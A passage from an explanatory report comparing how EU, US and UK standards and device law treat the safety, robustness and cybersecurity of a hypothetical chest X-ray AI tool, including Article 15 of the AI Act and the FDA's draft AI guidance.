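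If the same weakness let the intruder read old reports, the maker would have to deal with the leak under SW96. The risk would normally stay in the security file, because ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. It would enter the safety process only if the leak could lead to such harm, for example by making a patient avoid treatment.

The standards provide no comparable way to bring robustness results into the safety file. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural networks in any industry, and its results describe the model. A proof that small changes in brightness never remove a flag is not enough for the safety team to work out how many patients will wait. Someone must also find out how often real films vary by more than the proven amount, how many of those films show a collapse, and how often the tool then fails. AAMI 34971 identifies such hazards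 for the maker but gives no formula for converting a robustness result into a probability of harm. TR 5469 doesn't give one either, because it builds on IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for functional safety, rather than on ISO 14971.

This gap seems more serious than the missing route for leaks. Many leaks don't affect patients' physical safety, but poor performance on unfamiliar films is one of the most likely ways for a diagnostic tool to hurt somebody. A maker can fill the gap by testing the tool on groups of patients, as in the earlier example of portable films, but it has to design those tests itself.

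### The European standards for the AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. The Commission requested these standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. In its 2024 brief, the JRC called it crucial that they appear "well before August 2026", when most of the duties were then due to start. The standards did not appear in time, and the EU has since postponed those duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

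Only one standard, EN 18286, has completed the process. It sets out how providers of AI systems should organise quality management, including design, data, suppliers, monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents. It was published in July 2026, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that it is the first AI Act standard cited in the Official Journal. The citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Under the draft text in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), medical device makers can add the new requirements to the quality system they already have under ISO 13485, the usual standard for such devices, instead of running a second one.

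Following EN 18286 gives a maker a presumption of conformity only with the AI Act's article on quality management, not with its requirements on accuracy, robustness and security. The standards on those three subjects are at different stages of development.

An earlier draft covered accuracy and robustness together as Part 2 of a "trustworthiness framework", and comments on the Serbian version closed in January 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025). By July, Part 2 had become a standard on transparency. DIN, the German standards body, opened separate projects on 4 August for Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*. The committee therefore seems to have split the old draft in two. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public draft to citation, so neither new part looks likely to be cited before the second half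 of 2027. Another draft, prEN 18281, covers how to evaluate the accuracy of computer vision systems, which would include the X-ray tool.

Work on cybersecurity is further along. National standards bodies received CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN 18282*, for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. The draft covers data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. For each, the provider chooses measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve the problem, and to limit its consequences. The provider also has to consider what a tester acting as an attacker should know about the model. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation.

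The draft does not cover conventional security, which makers are expected to handle under other standards. It would not address the weak login that let intruders into Change Healthcare, so a maker who used the draft as a complete security checklist could miss the kind of attack that has done the most damage to health services.

The draft also contains two definitions of risk. The general one, taken from the AI Act, concerns harm, while the definition of cybersecurity risk concerns "loss or disruption" from an incident, and a note refers to harm to an organisation. The results of the cybersecurity risk assessment can feed into the overall risk process for the AI system, for which CEN and CENELEC are writing another standard, prEN 18228. Someone still has to translate "the tool was offline for ten days" into "about 2.5 more patients came to harm", because a small loss for the maker can mean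 serious harm to a patient. Similarly, the JRC says existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect individuals.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that delayed drafts could skip the final vote if national members supported them in the earlier round of comments. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) says that the committee would then address any comments in the next version. The measures also included a small group to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus. They had a point, because a standard might reach makers with a fault that commenters had already identified. If the Commission missed it too, following the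 faulty text would still count in a maker's favour. But without any standard, makers have to guess what an authority will accept.

Another complaint concerns who makes these decisions. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant had earlier questioned the Commission about the range of experts on the committee. The question is fair, because deciding how to show that a medical tool is robust enough involves deciding which patients' risks to examine, and engineers have no special authority to settle that alone.

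### Four documents for one car

Makers of road vehicles work with separate standards for safety, cybersecurity and AI. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the system's abilities are inadequate. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers cybersecurity, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI.

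When a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians hits one, the standard that applies depends on the cause. ISO 26262 applies if a camera chip failed. ISO 21448 applies if the camera worked but low sun hid the pedestrian, and ISO/SAE 21434 applies if someone tampered with the braking software. If the neural network was trained on too few examples of wheelchair users, both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply.

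ISO 14971 uses one process for hazards caused by malfunctions and hazards that arise without them. This suits diagnostic AI, which can harm patients even when it works as designed. The car industry handles the two separately, which has the advantage that a team working under ISO 21448 has to do more than show that the system has no faults. A medical device manufacturer whose engineers are used to looking for broken parts could also review the two kinds of hazard separately.

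Standards for cars also link security to safety. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate how an attack could affect safety, finances, operation and privacy, using the severity scale of ISO 26262 for the safety ratings. Privacy therefore gets its own rating in the same analysis, which is tidier than the medical arrangement.

The AI document, ISO/PAS 8800, is less well connected. Nolte and colleagues point out that it assumes engineers have analysed the safety of the whole vehicle before they begin on the AI. It requires them to trace requirements from the vehicle down to the model but gives no specific method for doing so. There is a similar gap between ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO 14971. In both industries, committees have written about the model and the product but left each maker to connect the two.

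Standards and laws can also define AI differently. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a model is AI only if human knowledge does not completely define it. Nolte and colleagues argue that the AI Act's wording could include any sufficiently complex system of rules, although the Act's preamble says it should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. A maker whose tool combines a neural network with a hand-written quality gate may therefore have to argue about which standards apply to the gate. Analysing both parts together would be safer whatever the definitions say, because an attacker can exploit either.

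### Processes and numbers

None of the documents in the table sets a minimum sensitivity for a diagnostic tool, a maximum loss of performance on blurred images, or a number of injuries that a hospital may accept. ISO 14971 requires the maker to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not supply them.

A sensitivity of 85% may be acceptable for a tool that only reorders a queue but alarming for one used to send unflagged patients home. The JRC therefore says that standards may not be able to set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, and should instead require providers to show that the thresholds they choose are appropriate.

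A fixed number can also lead makers to target the number instead of improving the tool. If a standard required 90% sensitivity, a maker could reach it by lowering the tool's threshold, which would give radiologists many more false alarms, or by testing the tool on X-rays in which a chest drain makes the collapsed lung easy to identify. The number could also be outdated by the time the standard was published. An accuracy under attack that seemed impressive when the committee began its work could by then be easy to achieve, or meaningless against newer attacks.

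The argument against relying on process is that two makers can follow the same standard and sell products that differ greatly in safety. Suppose one maker accepts 12 injuries a year in the invented hospitals and another accepts 40. Both set criteria, analyse hazards and keep records. The second could sell a tool that finds only 60% of collapsed lungs, and its certificate might look the same as the first maker's. ISO 14971 offers some protection, because the criteria should take account of the state of the art, and an auditor could ask why a maker accepts 40 injuries when a rival keeps them to 10. But the auditor would need to know the rival's results, and a maker has an interest in choosing a limit its product can meet.

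Technical standards in other areas set numerical limits. IEC 60601-1, the general standard for electrical medical equipment, allows no more than 10 microamperes to leak in normal use through a part that touches the heart. ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours for the most critical functions of a car. These limits work because a given current affects hearts in much the same way in every hospital, and hardware of one type fails at a fairly stable rate. A diagnostic model's error rate changes with the patients, the scanners and the decision threshold, so a single limit for all medical AI would be either too weak for some uses or impossible to meet in others.

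The argument is much weaker for a narrow type of product. All tools that flag collapsed lungs on chest X-rays process similar films and do similar harm when they fail. A standard for them could specify a hidden set of test films, with enough bedside cases and patients without drains, and require makers to publish sensitivity, specificity and coverage for each group in the same format. It could also set a minimum for each group, which a committee would revise every few years. Even without the minimum, hospitals could compare products and reject the tool with 60% sensitivity. The general standards would still be needed for anything the test films did not represent, including attacks and how each hospital runs its queue.

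Such a standard would cost money, because somebody has to collect the films, pay experts to label them and keep them secret from developers. Committees could start with products whose errors do the most harm and whose makers already sell to many hospitals, so the cost per patient would be small.

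## What regulators require in the EU, the US and the UK

Technical standards can be voluntary, but a maker must follow the law of any country where it sells its tool. The European Union has a law on AI that requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and applies alongside its medical device law. The United States and the United Kingdom have no equivalent national law for medical AI, so they rely on device law and guidance on how to apply it to AI.

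### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include most diagnostic software. For the invented X-ray tool, its five paragraphs would work roughly like this:

| Paragraph | Requirement | What the maker might do |
|---|---|---|
| 15(1) | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, held consistently throughout the life cycle | Set limits for each and keep testing after release |
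| 15(2) | The Commission encourages benchmarks and methods of measurement | Nothing, since the duty is the Commission's |
| 15(3) | The instructions state the level of accuracy and how the maker measured it | Print the sensitivity and specificity in the manual |
| 15(4) | The system is "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and deals with feedback loops if it keeps learning after release | Add a quality gate for blurred films |
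| 15(5) | The system resists outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance, including by poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality | Sign the films, check the training labels and test what the model reveals |

The Act leaves many of these terms undefined. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares them with the terms machine-learning researchers use and concludes that the Act separates robustness from cybersecurity by intent. Paragraph 4 covers accidental problems, such as blur or a new scanner, while paragraph 5 covers deliberate ones, including adversarial examples, which researchers usually discuss under robustness. Makers who cite research on "robust" models therefore have to check which paragraph it helps them comply with.

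This division conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which includes accidental events in its definition of cyberthreats. Yet the AI Act accepts a certificate under that law as proof that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, adds a similar provision for products that meet the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products. The X-ray tool's maker cannot use this second provision, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

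"Accuracy" is also a difficult term. Nolte and colleagues point out that researchers often measure robustness as the loss of accuracy when conditions change, so a model can look more robust on one measure than on another. Suppose the invented tool's sensitivity on portable films is 70% instead of 90%, while its specificity stays at 95%. The share of portable films it reads correctly falls only from 94.95% to 94.75%, because few of them show a collapse. A maker who reported that figure could claim almost perfect robustness for a tool that misses three times as many collapses on those films. The Act lets the provider choose the measure, so a notified body or a hospital should ask for sensitivity as well.

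The Act doesn't specify how to measure "consistent" performance either. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance over time could count, and note that some variation is unavoidable. Low variance is useful only together with a minimum level of performance, since a tool that found just 60% of collapsed lungs every month would also have low variance.

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and paragraph 4 requires as much as possible. Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 as explaining paragraph 1, within limits set elsewhere in the Act. Those provisions require makers to consider the intended purpose and the state of the art, balance the requirements against one another, and keep the remaining risk acceptable. Without these limits, "as resilient as possible" might oblige the maker to keep the tool from being used on any portable films, which in the earlier example required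 15,000 more urgent readings to avoid 12 misses.

For cybersecurity, the Act requires only that systems be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues infer a slightly lower standard, perhaps because a maker has less control over attackers than over errors. That reason is weak for a diagnostic tool. The maker controls its update channel, which an attacker could use to harm patients in many hospitals, but it cannot control how many patients are too ill to stand for an X-ray, a possible source of error.

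The Act regulates whole systems, whereas most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues argue that the maker must assess each component and then combine the results. This approach suits the invented tool, which has a quality gate that sends blurred films to a radiologist. The gate counts as a back-up plan, which paragraph 4 allows as a way to achieve robustness. The maker would have to test the gate too, including whether someone could use it to overwhelm the radiologists.

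A feedback loop arises when a system's outputs affect its later inputs. For example, radiologists might look less carefully at films the tool hasn't flagged, overlook some collapses and record those films as healthy. If the maker then retrains the tool on the hospitals' reports, the next version learns to miss similar patients. Paragraph 4 mentions only systems that keep learning after release, and the invented tool does not. Nolte and colleagues think other makers may still have to deal with feedback loops under paragraph 1, because the loops can make a model less accurate.

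Paragraph 5 also requires measures against "AI-specific vulnerabilities". Nolte and colleagues suggest identifying these by imagining that the model is replaced with a program whose rules were written by people. A weakness that would disappear is specific to AI. By this test, a poisoned training label is AI-specific, unlike a stolen password. The maker has to deal with both, but the test helps to divide the work between machine-learning engineers and ordinary security staff. Paragraph 5 also lists "model flaws", a term that has no established meaning in machine-learning research and that the test does not clarify.

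Paragraph 4 calls for technical and organisational measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical ones. Training staff to recognise a fraudulent login page is an organisational measure, so it is unclear whether the Act requires the maker to provide it. The Act does require hospitals, as users of the system, to take both kinds of measure to ensure they follow the maker's instructions.

### How the AI Act joins device law

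The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, that its software perform reliably and repeatably, and that its maker set minimum requirements for IT security. Software that informs a diagnosis normally also needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to check products. The AI Act classifies AI devices that need this approval as high-risk, so the X-ray tool would have to comply with both laws.

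The July 2026 regulation kept medical devices in Section A of the AI Act's first annex, which lists the product laws that apply together with the Act. It delayed the start of their high-risk duties to 2 August 2028. The notified body will check the AI requirements during its ordinary review of the device, so the maker will go through only one assessment. Notified bodies that already assess devices can make these checks if authorities have checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

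Other provisions are meant to reduce duplicate work. Makers can add AI risks to their existing risk files and quality systems. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that makers can skip the matching parts of the AI Act. This exemption is allowed only if overall protection does not fall.

If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the cut-off date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the Act's new duties until it significantly changes the design. This spares makers from redoing old approvals, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements. The maker of a tool that reads bedside X-rays badly might delay retraining it, because the better version could have to meet the whole Act. Device law would still require the maker to deal with an unacceptable risk, but not with every weakness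 that retraining could correct.

### Whether devices should stay under the AI Act

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would move medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's annex to Section B. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and its requirements take effect through later rules under the product's own law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree to the proposal. It had not become law when they adopted the July 2026 regulation, so the AI Act's duties and the August 2028 date stand unless they pass it.

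Device makers say that two laws make them prove the same things twice. The X-ray tool's maker already analyses risks, tests performance, runs a quality system and reports incidents under device law. Every extra document costs money, which is hardest on small companies, and notified bodies have limited staff. If approval of a good tool took six months longer, the invented hospitals would have about 45 more injuries, on the earlier assumption that the tool prevents about 90 a year.

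The case for keeping the AI Act's rules is that device law was not written for models that learn from data. The preamble to the July 2026 regulation lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency as risks specific to AI, and describes the Act as complementing product law without duplicating it. Notified bodies applying device law could ask about poisoned labels or adversarial examples, but the law does not name them, so some might not ask.

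Both arguments have force, and they conflict less than they seem to, because industry objects mainly to duplicate procedures while defenders of the Act want to keep its content. The EU separated the two for machinery. The July regulation moved machinery to Section B, but the Commission must write the AI requirements into machinery law, with a consistent level of protection, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Moving medical devices on the same terms would do patients little harm. Without a deadline for the replacement rules, however, makers could sell diagnostic AI for years without having to address the attacks named in Article 15.

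### Binding law in the United States

American law has no counterpart to Article 15. A maker needs the FDA's permission to sell most diagnostic software, and usually gets it by showing that the software is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The older device need not use AI, as long as the AI in the new one raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Makers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

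The most specific requirement, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, concerns security. Congress added it in 2022 to cover "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The invented tool, which runs in its maker's cloud, is one. Its maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with weaknesses after release, have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and provide updates that repair the most dangerous weaknesses as soon as possible. It must also supply a list of the tool's software components, so that when someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, the maker can check whether the tool uses that component.

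The FDA's quality system rule is also binding. It has incorporated the ISO 13485 standard since 2 February 2026, and it requires risk management throughout a product's life. However, the FDA generally does not check compliance when it reviews a claim of substantial equivalence. It relies mainly on inspections, which may happen after the tool is on sale.

The FDA's guidance explains how to meet these laws but adds no duties. The FDA states that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required. The cybersecurity guidance, which the FDA revised in February 2026 to match the new quality rule, recommends threat models, security risk assessments and tests. A maker may take another approach if it satisfies section 524B, but most will probably find it easier to follow the guidance.

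### What the FDA's draft on AI asks for

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices comes closest to treating safety, security and robustness together. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed it among the documents it wants to complete in the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

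Under the draft, the maker should provide a risk file containing a plan, an assessment and a report. The maker should also explain how the screen or manual controls the risks from missing or unclear information, for instance with a notice that the hypothetical tool has not read a film.

For validation, the FDA wants test data that are hidden from the developers and independent of the training data, for example from different hospitals. Results should be broken down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and equipment. The breakdown by equipment would reveal, for example, a tool that works badly on portable scanners. The maker needs enough patients to prove a result for a group only if it makes a specific claim about that group, but it should include reasonable numbers from every group. With only 20 cases from portable scanners, for instance, a measured sensitivity of 90% would be compatible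 with a true sensitivity of about 70%.

The draft also distinguishes between testing the model and testing the people who use it. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence usually comes from a study comparing how well doctors read images with and without the software. Such a study could detect the automation bias that Taib and colleagues found in breast screening, which a test of the model alone would miss.

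The draft covers robustness more briefly, saying that the maker should test "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as appropriate to the risk. It also encourages a plan for monitoring performance after release, though the FDA generally does not require one for devices cleared by substantial equivalence. This gap is significant because most AI devices take this route, and the draft warns that testing before sale may not control every risk from later changes.

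On security, the draft lists seven AI risks that an attacker could cause or exploit: data poisoning, copying a model or inferring details from it, evasion, data leakage, overfitting, bias and performance drift. The last three also occur by accident, but including them is sensible because an attacker could shift a model's inputs slowly so that the damage looks like ordinary drift.

The maker should do at least two kinds of security test. Fuzz testing feeds the software malformed inputs to see whether it fails, and penetration testing has people try to break in. Neither is designed to measure how easily an attacker could fool the model with a valid image. An X-ray altered by 1% per pixel is still a well-formed file, so the tool could pass a fuzz test and still miss the collapse. The draft suggests adversarial training against evasion. The maker should explain how it manages any loss of accuracy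 from that training or from differential privacy, so a maker whose sensitivity fell from 90% to 88% would have to justify the loss.

### Two axes for generative AI

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI proposes ranking risk along two axes. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes the first as what the software does and how independently it does it. At the lowest level, the software gives information, such as a risk score for a future heart attack, without directing anyone. At the next level, it directs an action, for example by strongly urging a patient to seek emergency care. Above that, it acts under a professional's supervision, and at the top it acts alone.

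The second axis is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. Prescribing an antibiotic for a confirmed throat infection ranks lower than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if a professional supervises both equally closely. The FDA is also considering ranking laboratory results, measurements and processed signals higher on this axis, because users often cannot check them.

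The first axis depends on what the software does in use, regardless of its label. A chatbot might begin by explaining headaches and, ten messages later, tell the patient to lie down in a dark room. The FDA questions whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes such advice less directive. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people using a chatbot often failed to recognise which of its suggestions were correct, which supports the FDA's doubt.

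Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, calls the wider proposal a "competency-based approach". The maker would first test the device's knowledge and safety on benchmarks, much as doctors sit examinations, and then confirm its performance in clinical conditions, as doctors work under supervision. Crowell & Moring list possible methods for the second stage, from running the device silently on past or current cases to a randomised trial.

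As Covington points out, the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each position would require, how the positions correspond to the existing legal classes of device, or which generative products count as devices at all. Both axes concern wrong outputs, so they fit safety better than security. A chatbot that gave correct advice but leaked patients' conversations could rank low on both. The FDA says the paper doesn't propose a policy change, so manufacturers don't have to follow it.

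### Device law in the United Kingdom

The MHRA applies the British principle of safety, security and robustness through the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives. The regulations require devices to be safe and to perform as intended, but contain no separate list of attacks on AI. They cover Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device law.

How closely anyone checks a product depends more on its risk class than on the principle. Under the 2002 rules, makers of devices in the lowest class can declare their own compliance. The MHRA has said that many AI products are in this class and that it intends to move many of them into higher ones, where an independent body would assess them. The invented tool's class would depend on its exact purpose, and a maker might argue that reordering a queue is not diagnosis. Patients would be better protected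 if the class depended on what happens when the tool misses someone.

Great Britain also accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark, so a manufacturer that meets EU law can often sell there without a second full approval. The EU's AI Act may therefore influence the tools British hospitals use, even though it is not British law.

British rules in force since June 2025 require makers to monitor devices more actively once they are on sale and to report serious incidents faster. In England, makers of health software must also follow an NHS standard, DCB0129, which requires a hazard log and a clinical safety case. A related standard, DCB0160, places similar duties on organisations that use the software, so hospitals would have to assess the hazards of using the tool in their own queue.

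The MHRA is testing how its rules apply to newer products in the AI Airlock, a "regulatory sandbox" (supervised trial programme) that began in 2024. The first products included software that drafts the summary of a radiology report and a system for monitoring AI in hospitals. The work covered false statements by language models, explanations of AI outputs and monitoring after release. Taking part does not authorise a product for sale. Under the July 2026 regulation, each EU country must have an AI sandbox by August 2027.

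In September 2025 the MHRA also launched a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new set of rules. It opened a call for evidence that December and planned to make recommendations in 2026. The government would have to change the regulations before any recommendation could bind manufacturers.

### The invented tool under all three regimes

The maker of the X-ray tool would face these main demands:

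| | EU, from August 2028 | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Benefits outweigh risks, instructions state accuracy, and a notified body checks both | Substantial equivalence to a device on sale, and a quality system with risk management | Device law's safety requirements, possibly on the maker's own declaration, and a safety case for the NHS in England |
| Security | IT security under device law, and resistance to the attacks named in Article 15 | Section 524B's plan, processes, updates and list of components | General duties under device law, with detail in guidance and NHS buying requirements |
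| Robustness | As much resilience to errors and faults as possible, within the Act's limits | No separate duty, but draft advice to test foreseeable changes | No separate duty beyond performing as intended |

Suppose the tool's sensitivity is 70% on portable films and 90% on others. In the EU, the maker would have to document accuracy for the patient groups it intends the tool for, and a notified body could ask about bedside patients. In the United States, a reviewer following the draft would ask for results by scanner type, but the draft does not require the maker to have them. In Great Britain, if the tool were in the lowest class, perhaps nobody outside the company would look at the figures before a hospital bought it.

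US law deals most clearly with flaws that outsiders find in a tool's software components, because it requires the maker to have a list of those components and a plan for repairs already in place. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires resistance to attack but does not itself require such a list.

EU rules would help the device maker more if the tool used another company's language model. The AI Act requires the model's supplier to agree in writing with the device maker on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply, whereas the FDA's suggested master file for such models would be voluntary.

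Testing for unequal performance across groups raises a privacy problem that the US and the EU handle differently. In its draft, the FDA asks for results by race and ethnicity, which EU law treats as especially sensitive data. Under the EU's July 2026 regulation, makers may use such data to find and correct bias only if other data, such as artificial records, would not be adequate. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias. These limits protect patients, but a maker that has deleted the data may need to collect the same kind again to check whether a later version has become worse for one group.

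None of the three regimes sets a minimum sensitivity for the tool, but they judge it against different benchmarks. US regulators compare it with a device already on sale. If that device found only 80% of collapsed lungs, a new tool that did the same could be equivalent to it while harming 20 patients a year in the hypothetical hospitals. The EU compares the tool with the state of the art, which rises as competing tools improve. A notified body, like an auditor under ISO 14971, can apply that benchmark only if it knows the competing tools' results.
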